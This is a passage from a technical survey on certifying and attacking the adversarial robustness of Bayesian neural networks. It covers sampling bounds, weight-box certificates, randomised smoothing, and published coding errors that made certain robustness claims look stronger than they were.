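The sampled-label measure of the previous section, p₂, counts changes in the drawn label instead. The randomness in p₁ comes only from the weights and reflects incomplete knowledge of which network is right, which statisticians call model uncertainty. The measure p₂ also includes data uncertainty, the ambiguity in the labels that would remain even if the weights were known, as with a digit that could be a 1 or a 7. Cardelli and colleagues found that, on images of ones and sevens, p₂ behaved roughly like p₁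 with δ set to the deviation that causes a misclassification.

### Estimating the probability from draws

Estimating p₁ or p₂ is like estimating how often a biased coin lands heads, except that each toss is a drawn network and requires a run of a verifier. The procedure of Cardelli and colleagues is:

1. Draw a weight vector from the posterior and, for p₂, a label for x*.
2. Check whether the drawn network fails on T.
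3. Update the observed share of failures, p̂.
4. Calculate how many draws the guarantee requires, given the results so far.
5. Stop if there have been enough draws, and otherwise return to step 1.

The guarantee has two parameters. The estimate may be wrong by more than θ with probability at most γ:

P( |p̂ − p| > θ ) ≤ γ

The Chernoff bound gives a sufficient number of draws that does not depend on p:

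n > ln(2/γ) / (2θ²)

With both parameters at 0.075, the values used in the experiments, this comes to 292 draws. The Massart bound needs fewer when p is close to 0 or 1, because the results then vary less. It depends on the unknown p, so the procedure replaces p with a confidence interval that it recalculates after every draw. If the upper end b of that interval is below 1/2, the condition is

n > (2 / 9θ²) · ln(2 / (γ − α)) · (3b + θ)(3(1 − b) − θ)

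where α is the probability that the interval misses p, here 0.05. For b = 0.1 the result is 171 draws, and smaller values of b need fewer. The Chernoff bound is better when the relevant end of the interval lies between about 0.23 and 0.79, so the procedure always uses whichever number is lower.

For the three networks at ε = 0.4, the procedure would return a failure rate between 0.125 and 0.275 in at least 92.5% of runs. A precision of 0.075 is coarse for a safety claim, because it cannot distinguish a failure rate of 5% from one of zero. Reducing θ to 0.001 would raise the Chernoff number to about 1.6 million draws. Increasing the confidence requires far fewer additional draws, since γ appears only inside a logarithm. With θ still at 0.075, reducing γ to one in a million takes 1,290 draws.

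The number of draws required does not depend on the number of weights, although each check takes longer on a larger network.

### Experiments on digits and traffic signs

Cardelli and colleagues compared posteriors from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, variational inference and Monte Carlo dropout. Their first network had 512 hidden units and distinguished ones from sevens. They let pixels change only inside a small patch and ran a verifier on every sampled network for a range of ε and δ.

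The three posteriors gave similar accuracy but different robustness. With Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the estimated probability of robustness fell gradually as ε grew or δ shrank. With variational inference, it also changed smoothly, but less markedly. With dropout, it dropped sharply from 1 to 0, so nearly all sampled networks passed or failed together, and the posterior behaved almost like a single fixed network. Cardelli and colleagues suggest that dropout underestimates uncertainty about the weights, which others had already observed in non-adversarial settings.

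They then tested networks on all ten digits and on a choice between two German traffic signs. The traffic-sign network had one convolutional layer with 25 filters and one fully connected layer of 256 units, with about 4.3 million weights. These tests used p₂ and replaced the verifier with gradient attacks, so apart from sampling error, the figures can only overstate robustness. Each image took about 120 seconds on average.

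For 50 test digits, the estimates under dropout again clustered near 0 and 1, while those under Hamiltonian Monte Carlo stayed closer to their mean. Dropout did well against weak attacks but badly against strong ones, where Hamiltonian Monte Carlo was more robust. On traffic signs, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gave the highest robustness in every test but was sometimes less accurate than the other methods.

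The better robustness may not come from a better approximation of the posterior. The traffic-sign network has more than ten times as many weights as Feng and colleagues consider practical for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, and the sampler took only five short steps between draws. Its draws may therefore have been far from the true posterior. If so, the comparison shows that the choice of approximation affects robustness, but not which approximation is closest to the true posterior.

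### Certified bounds from boxes of weights

A statistical estimate can be wrong with probability γ. *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks* instead calculates a lower bound on P_safe that always holds. The method looks for boxes in weight space that lie entirely inside H. A box gives each weight its own interval. If every network in the box is robust, the posterior mass of the box is a valid lower bound, and several boxes that do not overlap give a better one:

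P_safe ≥ P(H₁) + P(H₂) + … + P(H_M)

To check a box of weights, the method extends interval propagation to cover the weights as well as the inputs. Each multiplication then involves two intervals, and the smallest and largest products are always among the four products of their endpoints.

In the two-input example with ε = 0.2, x₁ runs from 0.8 to 1.2 and x₂ from 0.3 to 0.7. In the previous section's box of weights within 0.6 of their means, w₁ runs from 1.4 to 2.6 and w₂ from −1.6 to −0.4. The lowest values of w₁x₁ and w₂x₂ are 1.4 × 0.8 = 1.12 and −1.6 × 0.7 = −1.12, which sum to 0. Any slightly smaller box is therefore safe, and its mass of about 59% is a lower bound on P_safe.

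In a second box, w₁ runs from 2.6 to 4.6 and w₂ from −2.9 to 0.9. The lowest score there is 2.6 × 0.8 − 2.9 × 0.7 = 0.05, so this box is also safe. It adds nearly 12% of the posterior, which raises the bound to 0.71. The true value is about 0.95, and further boxes would bring the bound closer to it.

For large networks, the method repeatedly draws a weight vector, builds a box that extends a fixed number of standard deviations from each weight, and keeps the box if the output interval lies inside S. When the posterior is an independent Gaussian for each weight, the mass of a box is the product of the probabilities that each weight falls in its interval.

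Linear bounds can replace the intervals and are usually tighter. They have to handle the product of an unknown weight W and an unknown value z from the previous layer. If W is at least W_L and z is at least z_L, then (W − W_L)(z − z_L) cannot be negative. Multiplying out gives

W·z ≥ W_L·z + W·z_L − W_L·z_L

The right-hand side has no product of two unknowns, so the verifier can carry it forward as a linear bound. The same approach gives an upper bound.

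In 2023, Wicker and colleagues added an upper bound on P_safe. It uses unsafe boxes K₁, K₂ and so on, in which every network fails for some input in T:

P_safe ≤ 1 − P(K₁) − P(K₂) − …

Suppose w₁ runs from 0 to 1 and w₂ from −3 to −1.2. At the input (0.8, 0.7), the highest score in this box is 0.8 − 0.84 = −0.04, so every network in the box misclassifies this input. The box holds about 0.8% of the posterior, so the upper bound on the probability of robustness is 0.992. Interval propagation over the whole of T would not have shown this, because some networks in the box classify other points of T correctly. Attacks are useful here because they find points such as (0.8, 0.7).

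If the posterior is a stored list of draws from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a verifier can check each network individually, without using boxes. The lower bound is the total probability of the networks it can prove robust.

### Why the bounds loosen as networks grow

If the weights are independent, the posterior mass of a box is the product of the masses of its intervals, one per weight. With 1,000 weights and 99% of the mass in each interval, the box contains 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%, of the posterior. Adding more boxes hardly helps, because it would take an enormous number of boxes this small to cover a useful share.

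Wider boxes solve this part of the problem, and the width needed grows slowly with the number of weights. To hold half of a Gaussian posterior, a box has to extend about 3.4 standard deviations from each weight's mean with 1,000 weights, and about 5 with a million.

The wider box is hard to verify because every network in it must be robust, including those whose weights all sit at the worst ends of their intervals. This requirement is very pessimistic. If a layer adds up 784 pixels equal to 1, and its weights vary independently by about σ, the errors mostly cancel and the sum varies by about √784 × σ, or 28σ. A box that extends 3.4σ in each direction allows errors of 784 × 3.4σ, or nearly 2,700σ. Such combinations have practically no probability, but the verifier has to allow for them. Later layers widen the intervals further.

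The width of the posterior therefore matters as much as the number of weights. *BNN-DP* (Adams, Patanè and colleagues, 2023) describes the method as applicable only to small networks, to posteriors with small variance, or both. Some of the 2020 networks had more than a million weights, but *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio, 2024) reports that the standard deviations of their posteriors were only about 0.00001. Networks drawn from such a narrow posterior are nearly identical.

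### Published results and a programming error

*Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks* reports lower bounds for two networks. For a collision-avoidance network with 512 hidden units, the bounds computed using intervals ranged from 0.970 to 0.9999 across four properties. Using linear bounds instead raised the lowest to 0.980 but took about five times as long to compute. For a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 256 units, more than half of 100 test images had a bound above 0.9.

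Batten and colleagues found that the program behind these results overestimated P_safe. The published formula correctly multiplies the interval probabilities within each box and then adds the results across boxes. The program instead combined the intervals of all boxes separately for each weight before multiplying.

Suppose a network has two weights and two safe boxes whose intervals do not overlap, and each interval has probability 0.4. Each box has mass 0.16, so the correct bound is 0.32. The program would calculate 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, because it also counts unchecked combinations that take one weight from the first box and the other from the second. With thousands of weights, almost all the combinations it counts are unchecked. Batten and colleagues asked two experts to review the code without telling them that it might contain an error, and both found the same error.

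The 2023 results also need caution. Wicker and colleagues divided the inputs of an aircraft collision-avoidance system into 1.8 million small regions and calculated lower and upper bounds on P_safe for each, which took under three days on parallel hardware. They reported that P_safe was above 0.98 for 74% of the regions and below 0.05 for 21%, with about 6% undecided.

These figures do not follow from the listed settings of five boxes per region, each extending 2.5 standard deviations in each direction from a sampled weight vector. An interval of that width holds at most 98.8% of a weight's probability mass. With only 1,000 independent weights, fewer than these networks have, a box could hold at most 0.0004% of the posterior, and five boxes at most 0.002%. The runs may have used other settings, or they may repeat the 2020 error, which had not yet been discovered. The method is sound, but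 the percentages should be recalculated before anyone relies on them.

### Boxes that adapt to the network

Batten and colleagues also improved the search for boxes. The original method gives every box the same width in standard deviations, which may be too wide for one image and too narrow for another. Their first algorithm, Pure Iterative Expansion, starts with a narrow box and widens it step by step while the verifier can still prove it safe.

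In the two-input example, suppose the box is centred on the means and each step extends it by 0.25 in every direction. The first box, with a half-width of 0.25, contains 15% of the posterior probability. The second, with a half-width of 0.5, contains 47% and is still safe. The third, with a half-width of 0.75, fails the check, so the algorithm keeps the second box and its 47%.

Gradient-guided Iterative Expansion also changes the shape of the box. It calculates how the margin of the correct class changes with each weight, and extends the box further in directions that raise the margin or leave it unchanged. Many weights leave it unchanged, because small changes to the weights feeding a ReLU have no effect while the ReLU outputs 0. In the example, raising either weight raises the score at x*. A box that extends 0.6 below each mean and much further above is safe, and it holds 78% of the posterior,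 compared with 59% for the symmetric box.

Batten and colleagues reran the original method with the error corrected and gave all three methods the same number of verifier calls. The table shows the mean lower bound on P_safe over the test images. The weight counts are calculated from the layer sizes.

| Network (hidden layers × units) | Weights | Radius ε | Fixed boxes | Iterative expansion | With gradients |
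|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 1 × 128 | 102,000 | 0.025 | 26.0% | 56.9% | 58.4% |
| Digits, 1 × 256 | 204,000 | 0.025 | 22.0% | 50.0% | 51.2% |
| Digits, 1 × 512 | 407,000 | 0.025 | 10.0% | 35.0% | 37.3% |
| Digits, 2 × 256 | 269,000 | 0.001 | 72.0% | 74.0% | 74.0% |
| Digits, 2 × 512 | 670,000 | 0.001 | 22.0% | 22.0% | 26.1% |
| Digits, 2 × 1024 | 1.9 million | 0.001 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
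| Digits, 2 × 50, wider posterior | 42,000 | 0.01 | 58.6% | 67.3% | 71.8% |
| Digits, 2 × 150, wider posterior | 142,000 | 0.001 | 49.8% | 54.9% | 56.4% |

The new algorithms more than double the bound for the one-layer networks, but the bound still falls as network size increases. For the largest network it is zero, even though the radius is only 0.001, a three-hundredth of the usual radius for digits. Accuracy falls from 92% to 68% across the three larger two-layer networks, which explains part of the decline but not the bound of zero.

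The last two networks have posterior standard deviations of about 0.001, a hundred times those of the others. They are the more informative test, because networks sampled from the other, narrower posteriors differ too little for a probability of robustness to add much information. For the 1 × 256 network, 89% of correctly classified images had a bound above 99.9% or below 0.1%. Its average bound of about 51% therefore mostly reflects the share of images on which practically the whole posterior was provably robust.

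They also tested a CIFAR-10 network in which only the last three layers had uncertain weights. At a radius of zero, the bounds were 22.0% with fixed boxes, 27.1% with iterative expansion and 35.6% with gradients. P_safe at that radius is just the share of drawn networks that classify the unaltered image correctly. The network's accuracy was 72%, so even for this simpler quantity the certified bound is probably far below the true value. Gradients can raise the bound for an individual image by much more than they do on average. On one CIFAR-10 image they raised it from 36.5% to 97.8%.

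A few hundred sampled networks would give a closer estimate in most of these cases. A certified bound cannot be wrong because of an unlucky sample, but this advantage is currently available only for small networks or nearly deterministic posteriors. Sampling can make such errors very unlikely with moderate computation, though it still needs a verifier that can decide whether each sampled network is robust.

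### Randomness in a latent layer

A variational autoencoder consists of an encoder, which turns an input into a probability distribution over a short list of numbers, and a decoder, which turns a draw from that distribution into an output. The weights of both parts are fixed. The randomness comes from the latent layer between them, whose distribution depends on the input.

In *Support Is All You Need for Certified VAE Training*, Xu, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) train VAEs to have a provable limit on their error. For every input in T, the output error must stay below this limit with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small allowed failure probability. They look for a set of latent values, called a support set, that contains at least 1 − δ of the latent distribution for every input in T. The decoder's largest error on this set is then a valid limit, because the sampled latent value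 is in the set with probability at least 1 − δ whichever input the attacker chooses.

Suppose the latent layer is one-dimensional and, as the input varies over T, the encoder returns Gaussians with means between −0.2 and 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Each Gaussian has 95% of its mass within 0.98 of its mean, so the interval from −1.18 to 1.28 contains at least 95% of the mass of each. Interval propagation through the decoder then bounds the error on this interval.

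Xu and colleagues' construction resembles the safe boxes of a Bayesian network, since both reduce a random model to a deterministic problem on a set of random values. But they bound the probability separately for each input, so different inputs may fail on different draws, whereas P_safe is the probability that a single draw succeeds on the whole neighbourhood.

Box size is also much less of a problem in latent space, because a latent layer has far fewer values than a network has weights. With 32 independent Gaussian values, a box that extends about 3.2 standard deviations either side of each mean holds 95% of the probability. The box and the error limit computed from it change smoothly enough with the weights that training can reduce the limit by gradient steps. Earlier methods for autoencoders required a fixed latent variance or a limit on how fast the network's output can change. Xu and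 colleagues require neither, and report much lower worst-case errors on image and wireless-communication data, with a small loss of performance on unaltered inputs.

### Whether P_safe measures the right thing

Adams and colleagues object that P_safe is not directly related to attacks on a Bayesian neural network's decision. That decision normally comes from the averaged softmax outputs, whereas P_safe concerns individual sampled networks.

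A high P_safe does not guarantee a robust decision, because a few high-confidence networks can outweigh a low-confidence majority when their outputs are averaged, as in the traffic-sign example in the background section.

Wicker and colleagues present P_safe as a measure of compliance, meaning the share of the posterior that satisfies a specification. P_safe is worth reporting alongside the decision because two models can make the same decision throughout T even if nearly all draws from one are robust and only just over half from the other are. It is also the right quantity when a manufacturer installs a single drawn network in its devices and an attacker can read the weights.

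A stricter safe set connects the two quantities. If S requires the correct class to have a softmax value above a, then the average softmax value of that class is at least a × P_safe everywhere in T, because the robust draws contribute at least that much and the rest contribute no less than zero. *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks* states a general form of this inequality. With a = 0.6 and P_safe = 0.9, the average is at least 0.54, which is more than half, so the decision cannot change. The objection is therefore right about P_safe as usually calculated, with a safe set that only requires the correct class to score highest. A high enough threshold can guarantee that the decision stays the same, although fewer draws will satisfy it.

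Even the certified bounds hold only for the approximate posterior. Under variational inference, a certified lower bound of 0.7 on P_safe holds for the fitted Gaussians, but P_safe under the exact posterior could be 0.4 or 0.95.

Approximations that underestimate the uncertainty in the weights are the easiest to certify, because narrow posteriors keep the boxes small. A high certified bound may therefore partly reflect a posterior that is too narrow. Reporting the posterior's standard deviations with the bound, as Batten and colleagues do, lets readers judge how far the result goes beyond a proof for a single network.

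## Robustness of the averaged prediction

The average of a Bayesian network's outputs over its posterior is a fixed function, so the deterministic definition applies to it unchanged. Wicker and colleagues call this decision robustness. If ŷ(x) is the final answer at x, the network is decision-robust on T if

for all x in T, ŷ(x) is in S.

Unlike P_safe, this statement is either true or false.

The final prediction ŷ(x) is the one with the lowest expected loss, so it depends on the loss assigned to each mistake. If all mistakes have the same loss, ŷ(x) is the class with the highest average softmax value. If the network predicts a number and the loss is the squared error, ŷ(x) is the average output.

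### Three ways to average three networks

The example with networks A, B and C shows how much the kind of average matters. Their weights are (2, −1), (1, 1) and (3, −4), their probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and x* is (1, 0.5). Because all three are linear, averaging their scores is equivalent to using one network with the averaged weights, (1.9, −1.0). The averaged score at x* is 1.4, and the critical radius is 1.4 / 2.9, or about 0.483.

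At ε = 0.4, the lowest averaged score is 0.24, so the decision is robust although C is not. At ε = 0.49, the decision is not robust, even though A and B, which together have 80% of the probability, are both robust. It fails at (0.51, 0.99), where A scores 0.03, B scores 1.5 and C scores −2.43. C's negative score outweighs the other two, so the averaged score is −0.021.

A majority vote would be robust at this radius, because A and B predict "positive" throughout T and have 80% of the votes. The average softmax prediction is also robust. Softmax turns C's score of −2.43 into a probability of 0.08 for "positive", which limits C's influence, and the average at that point is 0.515.

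| Averaged quantity | Critical radius |
|---|---|
| Scores | 0.483 |
| Labels (majority vote) | 0.5 |
| Softmax values | 0.522 |

The loss assigned to each kind of mistake can matter even more. Suppose a wrong "positive" incurs three times the loss of a wrong "negative". The network should then output "positive" only if the average softmax value exceeds 0.75. The average at x* is 0.80, so the output there is still "positive", but the critical radius drops from 0.522 to about 0.09. A claim of decision robustness should therefore state both the average and the loss it refers to.

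### How decision robustness relates to P_safe

If P_safe is 1 for the condition "the correct class c scores highest", the averaged decision is robust. The proof takes two lines:

1. At every x in T and for every other class k, σ_c(f^w(x)) − σ_k(f^w(x)) is positive with probability 1.
2. The average of a quantity that is positive with probability 1 is positive, so c has the highest average softmax value at every x in T.

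The same argument works for averaged scores and for votes.

When P_safe is below 1, its value does not determine whether the averaged prediction is robust, or vice versa. With averaged scores, the decision at ε = 0.49 is not robust although P_safe is 0.8. With averaged softmax values, the decision at ε = 0.51 is robust although P_safe is only 0.3, because B is confident enough to outweigh A's narrow errors.

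The decision can be robust even when P_safe is zero. For example, two equally probable networks with weights (1, 5) and (1, −5) each have a critical radius of 1/6 at x* = (1, 0), so neither is robust at ε = 0.5. But a change in x₂ that lowers one score raises the other by the same amount, so the averaged score is x₁, which is at least 0.5 throughout T. The average softmax value is also at least about 0.54 throughout T.

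### Bounding the average with boxes of weights

Wicker and colleagues bound the average softmax value with boxes of weights, as they do for P_safe, but here the boxes need not be safe. A network that fails somewhere in T still contributes its softmax value to the average. For boxes J₁, J₂ and so on that do not overlap, the lower bound is

average softmax of class c ≥ P(J₁)·m₁ + P(J₂)·m₂ + …

where m_i is the lowest softmax value of class c over all inputs in T and all weights in J_i. Weights outside the boxes count as 0. The upper bound uses the highest value in each box and counts everything outside as 1. If the lower bound for the correct class is above 0.5, no other class can win.

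For the two-input classifier with Gaussian weights, the previous section found two safe boxes at ε = 0.2, containing about 59% and 12% of the posterior. The lowest scores in them are 0 and 0.05, which correspond to softmax values of 0.5 and 0.51. The lower bound is therefore only 0.36, too low to prove that the decision is robust. A grid of 36 boxes, each one standard deviation wide in each weight, covers nearly the whole posterior and raises the bound to 0.62, which is high enough. The true minimum is about 0.70. With 1,000 weights instead of two, a grid this fine would need 6¹⁰⁰⁰ boxes.

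The bound has a second source of error that more boxes cannot remove. It uses the worst input for each box separately, whereas an attacker has to choose one input for the whole average. For the networks (1, 5) and (1, −5) at ε = 0.5, each softmax value can fall to 0.12, so the bound is 0.12. No single input lowers both values that far, and the true minimum of the average is 0.54.

Wicker and colleagues also use upper bounds to certify that a network is not confident when it shouldn't be, such as when a digit classifier is given a picture of a shoe. They let S contain all outputs in which no class exceeds a threshold, such as 0.4. If the upper bound for every class is below the threshold, no change to the picture within T can produce a confident answer.

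They report several results of both kinds:

- For a digit classifier with 128 hidden units, the lower bound for the correct class stayed above 0.5 on average up to ε = 0.075.
- For pictures of clothing shown to the same network, they certified uncertainty up to ε = 0.06.
- For a network that distinguishes two traffic signs, they certified 53.8% of 250 images as correct at a radius of 2/255.
- For 398 of 400 images of random noise, they certified that the traffic-sign network was uncertain.

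These figures have the same problem as the published bounds on P_safe, because the listed boxes are too small. With about 102,000 independent Gaussian weights in the digit network, each box contains at most about 10⁻⁵⁵² of the posterior probability, so the formula would return bounds of practically 0 and 1. The listed settings for the traffic signs lead to the same conclusion.

Stored draws from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo do not have this problem because they need no boxes. On the collision-avoidance task, the gap between upper and lower bounds for such networks averaged 0.11 but reached 0.72 for a few inputs.

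The traffic-sign network also shows that making a network certifiable can reduce its accuracy. With ordinary training, the network was 98% accurate, but Wicker and colleagues could not certify any images. Training for robustness let them certify about half of the images but lowered accuracy to 72%.

### Averaging one layer at a time

A box of weights is poorly suited to bounding an averaged prediction because the bound must hold for the worst combination of weights in the box. Adams and colleagues avoid this in BNN-DP by averaging over the weights one layer at a time, starting from the output.

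Let z be the values in the last hidden layer. Once z is known, the average output depends only on the weights of the final layer. Call this average V_K(z). Each earlier layer then follows from the one after it:

V_{k−1}(z) = E[ V_k( ReLU(W_{k−1} z) ) ]

where the average runs over the weights W_{k−1} of a single layer, including its additive constants. At the input, V₀(x) is the averaged prediction itself. The recursion requires the weights of different layers to be independent, which is true of most posteriors from variational inference. Solving a problem backwards in stages like this is called dynamic programming, the "DP" in the method's name.

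For Gaussian weights, much of each step has an exact solution. A weighted sum of fixed values z is itself Gaussian, with some mean μ and standard deviation s, and its average after a ReLU is

E[ReLU] = μ·Φ(μ/s) + s·φ(μ/s)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and φ its density. If μ and s are both 1, the average is 1.08. An interval three standard deviations either side of the mean would only show that the ReLU's output lies between 0 and 4. In the earlier example of a layer that adds up 784 pixels, BNN-DP works with the sum's actual standard deviation of 28σ, whereas a box of weights has to allow for errors of nearly 2,700σ.

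The functions V_k are too complicated to minimise exactly, so BNN-DP bounds them from above and below with linear functions. A single linear bound would be very loose because a Gaussian has no largest or smallest value, so the method splits each layer's possible values into a main region, which holds nearly all the probability, and a remainder, and bounds each part separately. These regions lie in the space of the layer's values, which may have a hundred dimensions when the layer has a hundred thousand weights. Two regions per hidden layer were enough in almost all the experiments.

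Adams and colleagues compared BNN-DP with a method from *Make Sure You're Unsure* (Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues, 2021), which first cuts off the tails of every weight's distribution. That method ignores most of the posterior in all but the smallest networks. With two hidden layers of 48 units and a cut at three standard deviations, it covers only 0.1% of the posterior. Even so, BNN-DP certified larger ℓ∞ radii on handwritten digits, averaged over 100 images:

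| Hidden layers × units | BNN-DP | Method with a cut at 3 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 64 | 0.0150 | 0.0102 |
| 1 × 512 | 0.0131 | 0.0073 |
| 2 × 256 | 0.0049 | 0.0023 |
| 3 × 64 | 0.0032 | 0.0016 |

Depth reduces the radius much more than width does, because each layer adds another approximation. Even the largest radius in the table is a twentieth of the radius of 0.3 usually used for digits.

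The same pattern appears when the network predicts a number. Adams and colleagues calculated the range of possible average outputs for networks that model a robot arm. With two hidden layers of 64 units and an input radius of 0.001, BNN-DP gave a range of 0.07, compared with 10.8 for the other method. With three layers of 256 units and half that radius, the ranges were 69 and about 22 million, both too wide to be useful for this task.

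BNN-DP certified radii of 0.00007 to 0.00011 on convolutional networks for CIFAR-10, about 300 to 450 times smaller than the conventional radius of 8/255. The other method certified radii up to 0.00021, but only for the part of the posterior it kept. It took more than 200 seconds on average, compared with 2 seconds for BNN-DP.

### The worst tail of the posterior

An averaged prediction can be robust even when a small group of the networks performs very badly. At ε = 0.4 in the three-network example, the averaged decision is robust although C is badly wrong in part of T. *Risk-Averse Certification of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2024) addresses this with conditional value at risk, a measure from finance that averages the results over only the worst cases, which make up a chosen share of all cases.

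Suppose the result for each network is its lowest score in T. At ε = 0.4, these scores are 0.3 for A, 0.7 for B and −1.8 for C. The average over the worst 20% of the posterior is C's score of −1.8. The worst 50% also includes part of A's probability, and the average is

(0.2 × (−1.8) + 0.3 × 0.3) / 0.5 = −0.54

At ε = 0.1, the worst 20% averages 0.3, because even C is robust there. As the share shrinks towards zero, the measure approaches the score of the worst network, and a positive value then means that every network is robust. A share of 100% gives the ordinary average of the lowest scores.

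Unlike P_safe, the measure depends on how severe the failures are. If C's lowest score were −0.1 instead of −1.8, P_safe would still be 0.8, but the average over the worst half of the posterior would rise from −0.54 to 0.14. The certification method estimates the tail from sampled networks, so its guarantees hold with a stated probability. Approximations are also less likely to get the tail right than any other part of the posterior, because a method that underestimates uncertainty makes extreme networks too rare.

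### Randomised smoothing

The average can also run over noise in the input, with the weights fixed. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) start from any classifier h and add Gaussian noise η with standard deviation σ to every input value. (In this part, σ stands for the noise level and not for softmax.) The smoothed classifier g returns the label that h gives most often:

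g(x) = the class c with the highest P(h(x + η) = c)

The function g takes a majority vote over noisy copies of x. The probabilities are fixed for each x, so g is deterministic even though its definition involves noise.

Let p_A be the probability of the most frequent class at x*, and p_B that of the runner-up. The answer of g then stays the same at every point whose Euclidean distance from x* is less than

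r = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, Φ⁻¹ gives 1.28 and −1.28, so r is about 0.32.

The averaged prediction is robust because moving x* a short distance shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so most of the new cloud overlaps the old one. Suppose h assigns class A to 90% of the original cloud. A shift reduces this probability most when the border of the class A region is flat and perpendicular to the shift. The border is then 1.28σ from x*, and after a shift of length d the probability of class A is Φ(1.28 − d/σ). With σ = 0.25, it falls from 0.9 to 0.74 at d = 0.16 and to 0.5 at d = 0.32, where class A ties with its rival.

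The proof uses only the two probabilities, so it holds for any number and type of layers in h. Smoothing can therefore certify networks that are much too large for the box methods. Cohen and colleagues reported a certified accuracy of 49% on ImageNet at a Euclidean radius of 0.5.

These radii are small if the attacker may change every pixel. On a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values, the largest ℓ∞ ball inside a Euclidean ball of radius 0.32 has a radius of 0.32/√3072, or about 1.5/255. More noise permits larger radii, but h then has to classify noisier images.

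The formula is exact, but nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a large network. Cohen and colleagues run h on many noisy copies of the input and use a lower confidence limit for p_A. If 900 of 1,000 copies receive the correct label, the estimate is 0.9, but the lower limit at 99.9% confidence is about 0.87. With 0.87 for p_A and 0.13 as an upper limit for p_B, the certified radius falls from 0.32 to about 0.28.

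The certificate is therefore a statistical bound. An unrepresentative sample can make it wrong, here with a probability of at most 0.1%. Sampling also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label, the 99.9% lower confidence bound on p_A is about 0.99993, so the radius cannot exceed about 0.95 at σ = 0.25.

Sampling affects the answer as well as the proof, so the method allows the program to abstain when the vote is close.

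### Are Bayesian networks inherently robust?

Smoothing makes a classifier provably robust by averaging over noise, so averaging over weights might seem to do something similar. *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* (Carbone, Wicker and colleagues, 2020) argues for this. *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues, 2022) proves a central step that the earlier paper only conjectured.

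The argument assumes that natural images fill only a thin surface in the space of all possible images. If a network fits the data perfectly, its loss is zero everywhere on this surface, so the loss has no slope along it. A gradient attack can therefore increase the loss only by moving off the surface. The training data do not determine how the network behaves there, and for an infinitely wide network, another set of weights always exists that fits the data equally well but has the opposite slope off the surface. If the posterior gives both sets of weights the same probability, their slopes cancel in the average.

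The networks with weights (1, 5) and (1, −5) on inputs (x₁, x₂) are a simple case. If x₂ is 0 in every training example, the data determine the weight of x₁ but not that of x₂, so both networks fit equally well. Each is easy to fool by changing x₂, but their average does not depend on x₂.

Bortolussi and colleagues proved the cancellation using the fact that an infinitely wide Bayesian network behaves like a Gaussian process, whose posterior average has an explicit formula. This average is a weighted sum in which each term depends on x and one training input, typically through their dot product. If the data surface is flat and passes through the origin, any direction v at right angles to it has a dot product of zero with every training input, so a small step along v changes none of the terms.

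The result depends on infinite width, a flat data surface and the true posterior. Bortolussi and colleagues expect the effect to hold approximately when these conditions are relaxed, but have not proved it.

Even in the limit, the theorem does not prove robustness on T, because it only concerns the slope at points on the data surface. For example, an averaged score of 1 − 10x₂² has zero slope at x₂ = 0 but is negative once x₂ exceeds 0.32. A gradient attack that starts exactly at x₂ = 0 would not move, so it would miss the adversarial examples nearby, but an attack that starts at a random point in T would find them.

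The experiments seemed to confirm the theory. On handwritten digits, the two papers reported accuracies of 97.0% with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and 93.8% with variational inference under projected gradient descent (PGD). Feng and colleagues examined the published code, corrected the attack and obtained very different results:

| Posterior | Unaltered digits, re-evaluated | PGD, reported | PGD, re-evaluated |
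|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 95.89% | 97.0% | 2.19% |
| Variational inference | 97.35% | 93.8% | 0.07% |

In the original figures, accuracy for both posteriors was slightly higher under 40-step PGD than under the single-step fast gradient sign method. PGD should be the stronger attack, so this suggests that the PGD attack was not working properly.

### How the attacks went wrong

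The network's output is the average of the sampled networks' predictions, so an attacker should calculate that average first and then its loss. The main conceptual error was that the code calculated a loss gradient for each sampled network and averaged the gradients, which amounts to attacking the average loss.

The averaged prediction can be correct even when the average loss is high. Suppose three sampled networks give the correct class softmax values of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.001. With the negative logarithm as the loss, their average loss is 2.37. A single network with this loss would give the correct class a softmax value of 0.09 and would almost certainly misclassify the input. But the average of the three softmax values is 0.60, so the Bayesian network classifies the input correctly.

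The two gradients also point in different directions:

- gradient of the average loss = average of ∇(−log p_i)
- gradient of the loss of the average = average of (p_i / p̄) · ∇(−log p_i)

Here p_i is the softmax value of the correct class in network i, and p̄ is the average of these values. The second formula gives most weight to networks where p_i is still high. In the example, the two networks at 0.9 receive 99.9% of the weight. The first formula gives a third of the weight to the network at 0.001, although lowering that value further would hardly change the average.

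Two programming errors weakened the attack further. Some scores were so large that the computer rounded the softmax value to exactly 1, which made the calculated gradient zero. In 32-bit arithmetic, this happens once the leading score is about 18 above the others. The code also applied softmax twice, first in the network and again in the loss function. A second softmax turns values of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 into 0.45, 0.29 and 0.25, so the loss changes little even when the prediction changes a lot.

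Feng and colleagues advise anyone testing a Bayesian network to check that the gradients do not vanish and to increase ε until the attack succeeds. If it never succeeds, the attack is probably faulty, because with a large enough ε any image can be changed into any other.

### Tests with corrected attacks

Feng and colleagues also trained their own networks. They used 10 posterior draws for each step of the attack and 100 for each prediction. The table shows accuracy under PGD at the usual radii. They used a four-layer convolutional network for digits and clothing and the larger ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10. They did not run Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on ResNet-18.

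| Method | Digits | Clothing | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.57% | 6.73% | – |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.52% | 5.37% | 4.23% |
| Variational inference | 0.64% | 5.50% | 5.25% |
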